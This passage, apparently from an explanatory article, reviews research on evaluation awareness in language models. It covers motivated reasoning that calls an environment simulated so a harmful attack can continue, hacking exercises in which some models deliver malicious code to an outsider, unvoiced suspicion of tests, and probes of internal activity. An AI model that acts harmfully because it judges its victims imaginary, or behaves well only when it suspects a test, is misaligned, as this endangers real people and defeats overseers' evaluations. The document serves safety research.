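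All the faulty reasons favoured simulation, the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it, though they lacked the training information to confirm this. If they are right, the odds calculation describes such a model poorly, because it isn't weighing the evidence evenly. A model with a motive to doubt the economist's archive could treat even its consistent dates as evidence that the archive is fake.

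A second experiment tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Later Claude models did so in 1 per cent or fewer, but they also suspected a safety test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better conduct or from better detection of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which.

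A model that suspects its surroundings are fake can behave in the opposite way from one that suspects its conduct is being judged, because it has less reason to hold back if it thinks the victims are imaginary. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic had the same problem when it replayed a separate incident in simulation. Its newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

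Such statements also occur when nothing is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card (the safety report published with a model) that reports signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of everyday internal use. They recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has called its surroundings simulated.

### Doubt that the model doesn't voice

Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of one. Li and colleagues report that models which don't reason at length before answering mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, though it isn't clear that they are unaware of them. The rate can be high among models that do, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows it rising from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Asking the model directly whether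 it is being tested gives something closer to an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

The two measures can differ widely. When Ahlqvist and colleagues applied an earlier version of their method to Claude Opus 4.7, the model's score for voiced suspicion fell from 19 per cent to under 1 per cent. The realism win rate rose only from 3 to 11 per cent, so the model still picked out the real conversation 89 per cent of the time. Anthropic revised scenarios by hand for the second version of Petri until the model stopped mentioning a test, but a model revised against in this way may still often recognise the test.

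The model may not answer direct questions honestly, and Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does. If the model is openly available, researchers can also examine its internal activity. Other groups have found signs of evaluation awareness there in Llama-3.3-70B, and altering such activity in various models has changed their behavior. The economist could train a classifier on a model's internal activity as it reads genuine and invented archives, but the classifier might learn differences in style, as some classifiers for implanted beliefs seem to have done.

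She can at least check whether the condition affects the content of the review. If she shortens the halt from two years to three months and changes the documents to match, the review should describe smaller price rises and fewer buyers who permanently switched suppliers. If the conclusions stay the same, the model isn't using the condition, however it labels the text.

A change in the right direction still wouldn't prove that the model takes the earthquake to be real. Mythos 5 reached the conclusion that let it finish its task, and an assistant model working on the economist's review has the same incentive to go along with her premise.
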